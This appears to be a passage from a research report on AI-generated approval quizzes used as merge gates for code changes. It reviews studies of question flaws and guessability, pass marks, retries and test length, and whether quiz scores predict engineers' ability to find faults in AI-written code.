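A team could use software to look for the cues. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, reviewed 14 reports on such tools. One tool, SAQUET, checks questions against 19 rules and agreed with human experts on 94.13% of 5,149 decisions about whether a question broke a rule. But the experts found a violation in only 356 of those decisions, so a program that never reported a flaw would have agreed with them 93.09% of the time. This criticism comes from Moore and Diana, and Moore helped develop SAQUET.

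The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is more informative because it combines the share of real flaws that a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Depending on the subject, SAQUET scored between 0.60 and 1.00 at detecting a correct answer that stood out by its length, and between 0.53 and 1.00 at detecting words repeated from the question. It scored between 0 and 0.86 at detecting implausible wrong answers, and no higher than 0.46 at detecting questions with more than one correct answer. A program can compare lengths and match words, but judging whether a wrong answer is plausible requires knowledge of the subject. The scores are imprecise for rare flaws such as grammatical cues, which appeared in only five of the 271 questions.

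A model that repairs a flawed question can introduce new problems. Moore and Diana describe an experiment from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) in which three models rewrote questions from a test of truthfulness. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but software found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. In another reviewed experiment, people judged 17 of 20 repaired economics questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

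In *Automated item evaluation*, Maeda and Lu (2026) trained a model to predict which questions a large school testing programme had permanently rejected, rather than to look for particular flaws. The programme had rejected 34% of their 52,759 English and mathematics questions, for reasons that included poor statistical results, faulty content and bias. The model caught 64% of the rejected questions and passed 81% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 75%, compared with about 66% for accepting everything.

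Maeda and Lu could also make the model stricter. On mathematics questions, the stricter setting caught 91% of those the programme had rejected but passed only 56% of the good ones. The programme had rejected 39% of its mathematics questions, so a team using this setting would keep about 38 of every 100, including three or four bad ones. This could suit a quiz gate, because discarded questions are easy to replace. However, the model tended to recommend rejecting harder questions, and it was not given the answer keys. A similar filter for approval quizzes might discard the most demanding questions and keep some with wrong answer keys.

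### Screening a quiz before anyone takes it

Having models guess the answers is a more direct way to find guessable questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the answer options. Each model chose an answer and tried to infer the missing question. If the majority answer was correct, another model checked whether the inferred question matched the real one. A correct answer with the wrong question counted as a shortcut, such as choosing "soda can" because the other options weren't drinks. The best checking model agreed with people's judgements 82% of the time, while never reporting a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time.

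Balepur and colleagues don't count it as a shortcut when a model infers the right question, because the model has then used some of the knowledge that the test is about. For an approval quiz, both kinds of success are a problem, since neither requires the code. A team could adapt the method as follows:

1. Generate about three times as many questions as the quiz needs, and shuffle the options.
2. Use a simple program to compare the options' lengths and look for words repeated from the question. Over many quizzes, record how often the key is the longest option.
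3. Have several models answer from the options alone, then with the question added, and finally with the pull request's title and summary as well. Discard questions that they usually get right.
4. Give the models the diff and have them answer the remaining questions. Run the code where possible. If the results disagree with the key, discard the question or have a person check it.
5. Replace discarded questions with new ones instead of repairing them, and screen the replacements too.
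6. Every few months, give a batch of questions to engineers who haven't seen the changes, and compare their scores with the models'.

In step 3, the stage at which models start to answer correctly suggests what is wrong. If they need only the options, the options contain a cue. If they also need the question, general knowledge may be enough. If they need the summary, the quiz is testing whether people read the summary. One correct guess means little, since even if three models guessed independently at random, a majority would choose the right answer to a four-option question about 16% of the time.

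Step 4 is necessary because step 3 can favour questions with wrong keys. When a key is wrong, models that answer based on how code usually works will often fail to match it, which makes the question look hard to guess. But step 3 also favours questions about code that does something unusual, which are worth asking. One example is "Which transaction number does the second request carry?" An engineer who knows payments but hasn't read the function would expect the second request to reuse the first one's number, which it doesn't.

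If models can guess the answer to a question without reading the code, an approver's correct answer is weak evidence that they read it, though they may well have. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) makes a similar point about models, that being able to answer without the question doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has it.

Models may also be better guessers than people. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on school science questions, most of which have four options. When a model wrote down its guess at the missing question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where the model's answer was right and 9% where it was wrong.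 A reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to put that much effort into guessing. The models may also have seen some of these public questions in training, which wouldn't happen with a quiz written for a new pull request.

Some of the correct answers came from simple cues that people could use too. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" as the best demonstration of a heat-releasing reaction because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", Gemini chose the wrong answer.

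Säuberli and Clematide compared GPT-4's guesses with people's and found that GPT-4's guesses overstated how guessable the questions were. The native speakers also guessed very differently from one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement averaged 0.68 with the article and 0.14 without it, though the second figure rests on few answers. A single model is therefore unlikely to show how a whole team would guess. In step 6, about 100 answers from engineers would measure average guessability to within ten percentage points, and about 400 would measure it to within five, provided the answers cover many people and questions.

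A low score from the models doesn't guarantee that a quiz is hard to guess, either. Approvers answer questions from the same generator every day and may notice patterns, such as the correct option usually being the most cautious one. They may also know the codebase and how its regular contributors write. A model that starts each test in a new conversation has neither advantage, so the engineers in step 6 should include some who have already taken many of these quizzes.

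## How many questions, what pass mark and how many retries

Screening makes questions harder to guess, but some guesses will still be right, and people who understand a change will still get some questions wrong. How strongly a pass indicates understanding therefore also depends on the number of questions, the pass mark and the number of retries. The success rates in the examples below are illustrative assumptions.

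### What three correct answers are worth

If a quiz has three four-option questions and requires three correct answers, an approver who guesses at random passes one time in 64. If cues in the wording leave only two believable options per question, the guesser passes one time in eight.

An approver who understands the change may still misread a question or be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. If such an approver has a 90% chance of getting each question right, the chance of getting all three right is 0.9³, or 73%. Requiring all three therefore blocks 27% of the people the quiz should let through.

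A team wants to know how likely it is that somebody who passed understands the change. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(understands, given a pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of approvers who understand the change before anyone takes the quiz, s is their pass rate, and f is the pass rate of everyone else. Suppose 70 of 100 approvers understand the change and the other 30 guess between two options. About 51 of the 70 and four of the 30 pass, so 93% of those who pass understand the change. If only 30 of the 100 understand it, the figure falls to 71%, so the same score is weaker evidence in a team where most people skim.

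A fail is ambiguous too. In the first team, about 45 people fail, and 19 of them understand the change.

Few approvers guess at random, however. A more realistic case is the engineer who reads the retry loop and skims the rest. If this partial reader gets 70% of the questions right, the chance of passing is 0.7³, or 34%. If partial readers replace the 30 guessers, only 83% of the people who pass understand the change. The quiz then makes the right decision about 71% of approvers, compared with 70% if the button were unlocked for everybody.

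### Retries

If each attempt uses new questions and has the same chance q of success, the chance of passing within r attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^r. PR Quiz allows three attempts by default.

| Approver | Correct answers | Passes in one attempt | Passes within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the change | 90% | 73% | 98% |
| Partial reader | 70% | 34% | 72% |
| Guesses between two options | 50% | 12.5% | 33% |

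Allowing three attempts almost eliminates false fails, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of understanding. In the team where 70% understand, the share of passers who understand falls from 93% to 87% if the rest of the team are guessers, and from 83% to 76% if they are partial readers.

Repeating the same questions is worse, because the approver can rule out answers that have already failed. With two believable options per question there are only eight possible sets of answers, and even a blind guesser has only 64 to try. If the gate reports only "pass" or "fail", a blind guesser who never repeats a set of answers passes within three attempts about 5% of the time. If it marks each answer separately, this rises to 42%, and a fourth attempt always succeeds.

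All these figures assume that the approver learns nothing between attempts. New questions and a delay of a few minutes would encourage approvers to go back and read the code instead of guessing.

A team could also replace the retry with a second round. Approvers who answered the first three questions correctly would pass, and those who made two or more mistakes would fail. Those who made one mistake would get three more questions and have to answer them all correctly. Approvers who understand the change would pass 91% of the time, partial readers 49% and guessers 17%. This would remove most of the false fails while letting through far fewer partial readers and guessers than three full attempts would. Approvers who understand the change would answer fewer than four questions on average.

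### What more questions add

The standard way to predict the benefit of a longer test is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If k questions of the same kind have an average correlation of r with one another, then:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Answers to different questions are positively correlated when people who get one right tend to get the others right too. With an average correlation of 0.2, a three-question quiz has a reliability of 0.43 and a twelve-question quiz has 0.75. Sixteen questions would reach 0.8, which testers commonly regard as good, but would take over half an hour at Berdy's pace of about two minutes per question.

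The formula assumes that the sixteenth question is as good as the first. That is reasonable for a school subject, but a question generator would run out of different things to ask about an 11-line function well before the sixteenth question.

Answers to questions about the same code also tend to be right or wrong together, since an engineer who misreads the loop may get every question about it wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) advises treating questions that share one case as a single unit. At the extreme, an approver in the three-question example would get every answer right or every answer wrong. The approver who understands would then pass 90% of the time instead of 73%, but the partial reader would pass 70% of the time instead of 34%. Real quizzes probably fall between this case and fully independent answers. Spreading the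 questions across the whole change reduces the overlap.

A quiz needs more questions if people can guess the answers. Let c be the chance that someone who can't work out the answer gets it right anyway. Peh and colleagues show that, for a person with an even chance of knowing the answer, the question provides only (1 − c)/(1 + c) as much information as one that nobody could guess. For the same precision, a test therefore needs 1.67 times as many questions when c is 25% and three times as many when c is 50%, which is roughly the chance when a question has only two believable options.

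Peh and colleagues developed this argument for job tests in which candidates may use an AI model. There, c is the success rate of someone who just pastes the task into the model. The argument also applies to an approver who pastes quiz questions into a chatbot. If the chatbot is nearly always right, c is close to 1 and adding questions barely helps.

Reliability isn't quite the right target for a gate, because it measures how well scores separate people from one another, while a gate only has to put each person on the correct side of the pass mark. If everyone on a team understood every change, their scores would differ only by chance and the reliability would be close to zero, yet the gate might make hardly any mistakes. In *Challenging the norm*, Schauber and Homer (2025) resampled 15 medical exams from the University of Oslo at various lengths and pass marks. An exam needed about 100 questions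 to be reliable enough, regardless of the pass mark, but 50 were enough for pass-fail decisions to be 95% accurate on average when no more than 5% of students failed.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because if only 5% of students deserve to fail, passing everyone without an exam is also right 95% of the time. But Schauber and Homer are right that the number of questions needed depends on how close people are to the pass mark. A short quiz can separate approvers who read a change carefully from those who never opened it, but detecting those who read only part of it takes many more questions.

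### Setting the pass mark

Requiring every answer to be right becomes harsher as a quiz gets longer. An approver who gets 90% of questions right would pass a 12-question quiz on those terms only 28% of the time. Allowing a mistake or two works better:

| Correct answers required | Understands the change | Partial reader | Guesses between two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 97% pass | 78% pass | 50% pass |
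| 3 of 3 | 73% | 34% | 12.5% |
| 9 of 12 | 97% | 49% | 7% |
| 10 of 12 | 89% | 25% | 2% |
| 11 of 12 | 66% | 9% | 0.3% |

Ten out of twelve is better than three out of three for every group, but it takes about 24 minutes instead of six.

The choice between a pass mark of nine, ten or eleven depends on how harmful a false pass is compared with a false fail. For the team with 70 approvers who understand and 30 partial readers, raising the pass mark from ten to eleven prevents about five false passes and causes about 16 more false fails, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass is more than about three times as harmful as a false fail. Requiring all twelve is worthwhile only if a false pass is more than about 12 times as harmful, which might be true when a change could charge customers twice.

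In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie give the example of licensing airline pilots, where passing someone who should fail is clearly a worse mistake than failing someone who should pass. They add that if one of the two mistakes does no harm, no pass mark is needed.

Testing organisations usually start from the questions themselves. In the method named after William Angoff, a panel of judges imagines a borderline test-taker, someone who only just deserves to pass. For a gate, this might be an engineer who understands the change just well enough to be trusted to approve it. Each judge estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates:

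pass mark = p̄₁ + p̄₂ + … + p̄ₖ

For the strong questions about the payment function, the judges might settle on 0.9 for the purpose of `return`, 0.7 for tracing the four requests and 0.8 for the effect of deleting line 8. The pass mark would be their sum, 2.4 out of 3. The team would have to round this to a whole number, and choosing three instead of two lowers the partial reader's chance of passing from 78% to 34%. On a 12-question quiz of the same average difficulty, the pass mark would be 9.6, and rounding it would matter less.

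In an older method, by Leo Nedelsky, judges decide which wrong options the borderline person could rule out. If the borderline engineer could rule out two of the four answers to the tracing question, the estimate for that question would be 1/2.

Neither method finds a single correct pass mark. Zieky and Perie stress that different panels will set different marks, and recommend checking the result against real scores. The people responsible for the test can then adjust the mark to make the more harmful kind of mistake less likely. Zieky and Perie also cite research suggesting panels of 10 to 15 judges, which isn't feasible for a quiz that one engineer will take the same day. A team could hold the discussion once for each kind of question and reuse the estimates in every later quiz.

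A fixed percentage is easier but treats approvers unequally, because every approval quiz is a new version and versions can vary in difficulty. FSBPT, the federation of American physical-therapy licensing boards, warns that 70% on an easy version of a test is not the same as 70% on a difficult one.

Some questions may also deserve more weight than others. Peh and colleagues propose a scoring system in which a serious failure limits a person's result, however good the rest of the work is. A payments team might block anyone who gets the question about the lost reply wrong, but allow one mistake elsewhere. However, Zieky and Perie point out that when people must pass each part of a test separately, the least reliable part decides who passes, and a single question is about as unreliable as a part can be. The team would need to check that question's answer key especially carefully.

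### How AI-written questions perform in exams

Exam writers judge a question mainly by its difficulty and its discrimination. Difficulty can be measured as the share of people who get the question wrong. Discrimination is how much better strong test-takers do on it than weak ones. One measure is the share of correct answers among the top 27% of scorers minus the share among the bottom 27%. If strong and weak test-takers do equally well, the wording may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong.

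Most research on AI-written questions doesn't report such statistics. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies that does. For each course, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from the syllabus and past assignments, judged them, checked the answer keys and picked the ten hardest of at least 20 for a test. These tests were taken by 1,208 students in 71 American college classes. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered expert-written questions from an Advanced Placement practice exam, which prepares high-school students for college credit.

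Students got 60% of the AI-written questions right and 39% of the expert-written ones. Discrimination, which is how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, averaged 1.3 for the AI-written questions and 1.2 for the expert-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Average reliability was 0.79 for the AI-written tests and 0.72 for the expert-written tests, at the ability level each test measured best.

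The comparison between AI-written and expert-written tests isn't fair, because Isley and colleagues did not assign the tests at random. Every class with expert-written questions was a statistics class, and a model had selected those questions too, preferring difficult ones. Instructors could also set the tests as homework. Still, the AI-written tests clearly worked as exams, and models newer than o3-mini could probably do better. But cutting a ten-question test with a reliability of 0.79 to three questions would reduce its reliability to about 0.53, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

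For *From Model to Classroom* (2025), Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues gave 284 primary-school pupils in Portugal 124 questions about short stories. People wrote 33 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote 33 and Google's Gemma 2 wrote 33. The other 25 came from a two-step method in which a small model wrote the question and Gemma 2 added the answer options. Human-written questions were slightly harder (pupils got 23% wrong on average) and slightly better at separating stronger pupils from weaker ones (a discrimination score of 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the two-step method), but neither difference was statistically significant.

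Pupils chose the models' wrong options less often than the human-written ones. A four-option question effectively has only three options if nobody believes one of them. Of GPT-4o's 33 questions, 18 had at least one wrong option that no pupil chose, compared with 14 of the 33 human-written questions.

These results are for questions that had already passed a review. Teachers and publishing staff had rejected 56 of the original 180 questions, including 12 of the 45 written by GPT-4o and 12 of the 45 written by people. A merge gate has no such reviewers, so at GPT-4o's rejection rate, about 61% of three-question quizzes would contain at least one question that the reviewers would have removed. Some of the flaws were only clumsy wording, though, and the models date from 2024.

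Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, studied a questionnaire about body awareness, which has no right or wrong answers. They randomly assigned 178 people to the original, a close rewording by ChatGPT, or a version that ChatGPT wrote from a brief description. Reliability was similar (0.84, 0.78 and 0.82), but the version written from a description seemed to measure two separate qualities instead of one. In the close rewording, different statements were easiest to agree with than in the original, though with only 56 to 65 people per version, some of that difference may be noise. Still, the results suggest that similar reliability doesn't prove two tests measure the same thing.

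A question with good exam statistics may not be a good approval question. Isley and colleagues estimated a single ability for each student, partly from a general test of quantitative reasoning at the start of term. In their sense, a question discriminates well if generally able students do better on it. An approval quiz has to distinguish between two equally able engineers, only one of whom has read the change. A question that any good engineer could answer from general knowledge might discriminate very well in an exam but be useless in an approval quiz.

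### Questions that only one or two people answer

An exam board can also try out a question on hundreds of students, drop it if the statistics are poor, and otherwise reuse it for years. A gate generates a question for one change, and only one or two people answer it. If the only approver gets it wrong, the question may have been too hard, the answer key may have been wrong, or the approver may not have read the code, and there is no way to tell which from the answer alone. In the Portuguese study, each question got roughly 45 answers, and the margin of error on a typical question's difficulty was still about 12 percentage points.

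One way round this is to write interchangeable questions from a template, so that answers to one give some evidence about answers to the others. Peh and colleagues explain that test designers separate the features that change a question's difficulty, called radicals, from those that shouldn't, called incidentals. In a template for questions about how many requests a function sends if nobody replies, the function's name is an incidental, while whether the loop uses `<` or `<=` and whether other code can end it early are radicals.

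An exam writer can hold constant the features that affect a question's difficulty (its "radicals"), but at a merge gate the code determines them. So two questions from the same template may differ greatly in difficulty, as Jask's questions about students' Java programs did. Features that don't affect difficulty for people may affect it for models, so Peh and colleagues would test every variant separately to measure how often an AI model can answer it alone.

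Another approach is pooled calibration, which estimates the properties of many questions together. Isley and colleagues needed it because they had an average of only 17 students per class. Their model gives the chance of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The model assumes the difficulties come from one common distribution and the discriminations from another. When few students have answered a question, the model pulls that question's estimated difficulty and discrimination towards the averages for all questions.

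After a single answer, a new question's estimated success rate still depends almost entirely on the average for past questions from the same template. Suppose that average was 80%, and the team gives it the weight of 20 answers, 16 of them correct. If the first approver gets the new question right, the estimate rises to 17/21, or 81%. If the approver gets it wrong, the estimate falls to 16/21, or 76%. Neither result is much evidence of whether the question has a wrong answer key.

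Pooling answers is more useful for judging the templates and the question generator. A team that gives 200 three-question quizzes, with questions drawn evenly from six templates, collects 100 answers for each template. That is enough to notice that approvers rarely miss questions about purpose but often miss tracing questions, and to adjust the pass mark accordingly. The averages can mislead if experienced engineers get the harder changes. Isley and colleagues handled a similar problem by giving every student the same test at the start of term. A company could occasionally ask several engineers to take a quiz on the same old change, though this would take more of their time.

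Simulated test-takers cost much less. Isley and colleagues mention earlier work that used language models as simulated students to help build equivalent versions of a school test with much less data from real pupils. But current models may be too good at answering questions about code. The models in Yeltekin and Bauer's experiment made no mistakes, and if every simulated test-taker gets full marks, the results can't be used to estimate the questions' difficulty or discrimination.

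A team could weaken the simulated approvers by limiting what they see, as in the screening for guessable questions. For example, a copy of a model that is given only the retry loop could stand in for an approver who read only that part. This test needs a fair number of runs. Peh and colleagues calculate that if such a copy gets a question wrong five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 wrong answers in a row.

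Models are also poor at predicting which questions people find difficult. Leite and colleagues had each model rate the difficulty of its own questions. Pupils got wrong 31% of the questions that GPT-4o rated harder, compared with 13% of those it rated easier. For Gemma 2 the figures were 26% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the models rated the finished questions, their ratings agreed more closely with the experts' opinions than with the pupils' results. A team that used a model in place of Angoff's judges could therefore set a pass mark that seems right to experts but is wrong for the people taking the quiz.

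## Whether quiz scores track the ability to find faults

If engineers who do well on the payments quiz are no more likely to notice the double charge than engineers who do badly, no pass mark, number of questions or limit on retries will help the gate catch it. Testing this requires an experiment that records both quiz scores and faults found in the same work, and nobody appears to have published one for AI-written approval quizzes. Three experiments from 2026 each provide part of the answer. In one, people searched for planted faults in code they had written with or without AI, but took no quiz. In another, students took a quiz about their own code and then had to extend it. In the third, developers took a quiz, partly on debugging, about a programming library they had just used.

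### Planted faults as a yardstick

Finding a fault is closer to an approver's job than answering a quiz question about the code's retry limit, because it requires comparing what the code does with what it should do. If researchers plant the faults, they can also score approvers against a known answer, whereas nobody knows how many faults a real change contains.

Few studies of code comprehension have asked people to find bugs. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended an earlier survey of the field and counted 37 studies that asked comprehension questions, 30 that asked people to predict a program's output, and only nine that asked them to find a bug. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 experiments and found that the choice of measure was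 among the three most common concerns researchers raised about their own results. Across all types of concern, only 31 of 409 mentions cited supporting evidence.

Arvan and colleagues compared 14 measures with expert opinion. Five senior engineers ranked eight short Java methods by how hard they were to understand, and 44 students answered questions about the same methods. The time students took to work out a method's output correlated at 0.86 with the engineers' ranking. For questions about syntax, such as whether a constant appears in a condition, the correlation was −0.21 for time and −0.37 for accuracy, though with only eight methods neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

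This is another reason to prefer tracing questions to questions about names. But the experiment measured how hard the code was, not how well a particular person understood it, and it included no bug-finding tasks. A gate also couldn't rely much on answering times, because an approver who pasted each question into a chatbot could answer quickly without understanding the code.

### Self-written, AI-assisted and unseen code

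Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with a chatbot running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third. The researchers didn't mention that a comprehension test would follow, because participants might then have studied the code unusually hard.

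Each solution had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted four faults in it, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition or a plus sign changed to a minus. Participants received a ready-made solution with five faults for the task they had only read about. They searched all three programs for faults, with the task descriptions beside the code and no other help.

| | Self-written | Written with AI | Never seen before |
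|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked lines that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The middle column corresponds roughly to an engineer who has directed an agent, and the last column to a reviewer who had no part in the work. People in the reviewer's position missed a third of the faults, even though they knew there were faults to find, had a description of the correct behaviour and were checking a single short method. They also raised far more false alarms. If quizzes help people find faults, reviewers seem to need them more than the engineers who directed the agent.

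The gap between self-written and AI-assisted code is less certain. Oertel and colleagues measured the time participants needed per fault found, which combines speed and success. This time was about 22% shorter for self-written code than for AI-assisted code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%. The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code was much clearer, at 52%.

The experiment partly measured memory. Participants said they had spotted 59% of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. Memory helped only because the experimenter planted the faults after the code was finished, so a changed line could look wrong to someone who remembered it. An agent's own faults are in the code from the start. An engineer who had watched the agent write line 4 of the payment function would remember it exactly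 as it stands, so memory would not help them notice the fault. Authors would therefore probably find fewer of an agent's real faults than the table suggests.

The planted faults were also small mistakes that contradicted a description shown on the same screen. None resembled the double charge, which breaks a rule that appears in neither the code nor the agent's summary.

Participants rated their own programming skill on a five-point scale, and they needed 37% less time per fault found for each step up the scale. Skilled programmers may also do better on quizzes, so quiz scores and faults found could be correlated even if the scores did not depend on whether someone had read a particular change.

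### What scores on one's own code predict

In the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students took a quiz about their own code. Those who used the coding agent finished sooner and met more requirements than those who used the snippet chatbot, but did worse on the quiz.

| Kind of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
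| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first three differences are statistically significant. A gate might ask three questions of one kind and require three correct answers. If everyone performed at their group's average, 25% of the agent group and 64% of the chatbot group would pass a gate that asked about purpose. If it asked about the effect of a change, 41% and 42% would pass. The gap would be widest if it asked people to choose between snippets, with 21% and 88% passing.

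Choosing between snippets is also the task least connected to oversight, because it tests only whether people recognise their own code. Predicting the effect of a change seems much closer to an approver's job, but those questions did not separate the groups. The chatbot group scored lower on them than on any other kind, so their being easy, as Balepur and colleagues suspect, doesn't explain the result well on its own. The questions may have tested general knowledge of web pages, which both groups had to a similar degree.

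After the quiz, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a new way to win, different colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. Everyone now had only the snippet chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent group's better starting code made up for its weaker understanding of that code.

Students with higher quiz scores extended their games more successfully, even after controlling for the quality of the original game, the tool used and programming background. The statistical model explained 5% of the variation in extension success before quiz scores and the quality of the original game were added, and 34% afterward (22% according to a figure caption in the paper). This is the best evidence so far that a quiz about a specific piece of code predicts something people later do with that code. But it is a correlation, and extending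 code differs from checking it. A student can put a reset button in the right place without noticing that the game detects ties incorrectly.

The quiz also measured general ability. Before starting, the students answered 12 questions about HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages used to build web pages. In both groups, those who did well on this background test also tended to do well on the quiz about their own code. Background, the tool used and the interaction between them together explained 40% of the variation in quiz scores. In the agent group, background made no clear difference to the quality of the game, because the agent could make up for a student's lack of skill in building it, but not in answering the quiz.

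At a merge gate, a strong engineer who skimmed the diff could therefore outscore a weaker one who read every line. The correction for background doesn't remove this problem from the extension results, because twelve questions measure skill imprecisely. Some of the apparent effect of understanding the code may still be an effect of skill.

The scores may also reflect how people reviewed the code. Seven agent users who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the quiz, while six who let edits through by typing their next request averaged 62%. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the background test (71% against 60%). The difference in quiz scores remained after a correction for background, but with so few people it is only weak evidence. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average.

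Working code is weak evidence that the person who submitted it understands it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), which tested GitHub's Copilot assistant on an existing codebase, the participant with the best task performance passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. That participant described copying and pasting the first solution Copilot gave.

### A quiz that included debugging

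In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. A random half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI, covering debugging, code reading and concepts.

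The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The difference between the groups is substantial, but their scores overlapped a great deal, which matters when a quiz is used to judge individual approvers.

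The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which Shen and Tamkin think made the developers better at debugging. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, questions about what is wrong with a piece of broken code may be better than other questions at distinguishing people who worked through a problem from people who handed it to AI.

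However, the quiz covered the Trio library, not the code each developer had just submitted, so an approver who already knew Trio well could get full marks without opening the diff. The result is therefore evidence about who will be able to supervise AI-written code in future, and only indirect evidence about who has checked a particular change.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 developers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

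| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
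| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 86% is weak evidence that developers should let AI write the code and then ask about it, because it comes from only two people, who may have been good programmers with good questions. The four developers who repeatedly had the assistant debug their code took the longest and scored the lowest. This is also weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat time spent on a change as a sign of understanding.

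The pilot studies suggest that people may cheat on an unsupervised quiz. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, 25% still did, including for the quiz, so the researchers had to change platforms and check screen recordings. In a later pilot, participants scrolled between questions to work out the answers, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. An engineer who needs to merge a change by the end of the day has more reason to cheat than these participants did, and a merge gate doesn't record the screen.

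All three experiments used models far behind today's. When a model makes fewer mistakes, people have less to fix and may engage with the code even less. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a more powerful model's code might be easier to understand because it might better match developers' expectations.

### Whether it would be enough to ask

If approvers know how well they understand a change, a team could replace the quiz with the question "How well do you understand this?", which would take a few seconds to answer and need no answer key.

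Balepur and colleagues asked students to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they understood how their code worked. These ratings explained about a third of the variation in quiz scores. A second rating, of how easily the students could add features without AI, explained 20% of the variation in how well they extended the game. The model that combined the 12-question quiz, the background test, the original game and the tool explained only slightly more, 22% by the lower figure. In the fault-finding experiment, each additional point in people's ratings of their own understanding of a solution was associated with about 20% less time per fault found.

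*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and stops the program if it isn't. In the payment function, an assertion might check that an order is marked "unpaid" only if no charge went through. Some researchers hope that people could check a few assertions instead of reading all of an AI model's code. To test this, Kaufman's team had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judge ten AI-written assertions about short functions.

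The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion for this function required duplicates from the first list to appear in the result, so it would have failed on correct output. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

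Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Explanatory comments didn't help overall, and comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 without improving accuracy. An agent's summary of its own change often leaves something out too, so it might reassure an approver in the same way.

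These findings are compatible because a correlation measures only the order of the ratings, which can be roughly right even if nearly everyone rates themselves too highly. A gate works only if the ratings themselves are also accurate. Of the 33 people whose ratings Oertel and colleagues analysed, 27 rated their understanding of their AI-assisted code a 4 or a 5, and 18 rated it the same as their understanding of their self-written code. A gate that required a 4 would have let most of them through, although participants as a whole missed a fifth of the faults in the AI-assisted code.

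People may also know how familiar they are with a program without knowing which of their judgements about it are wrong. The students who built the game and the participants who solved the Java tasks had spent time running their code and seeing it fail. The programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues answered questions about functions they had not written, spent about two minutes on each question, and got no feedback. A reviewer at a merge gate is in much the same position as those programmers.

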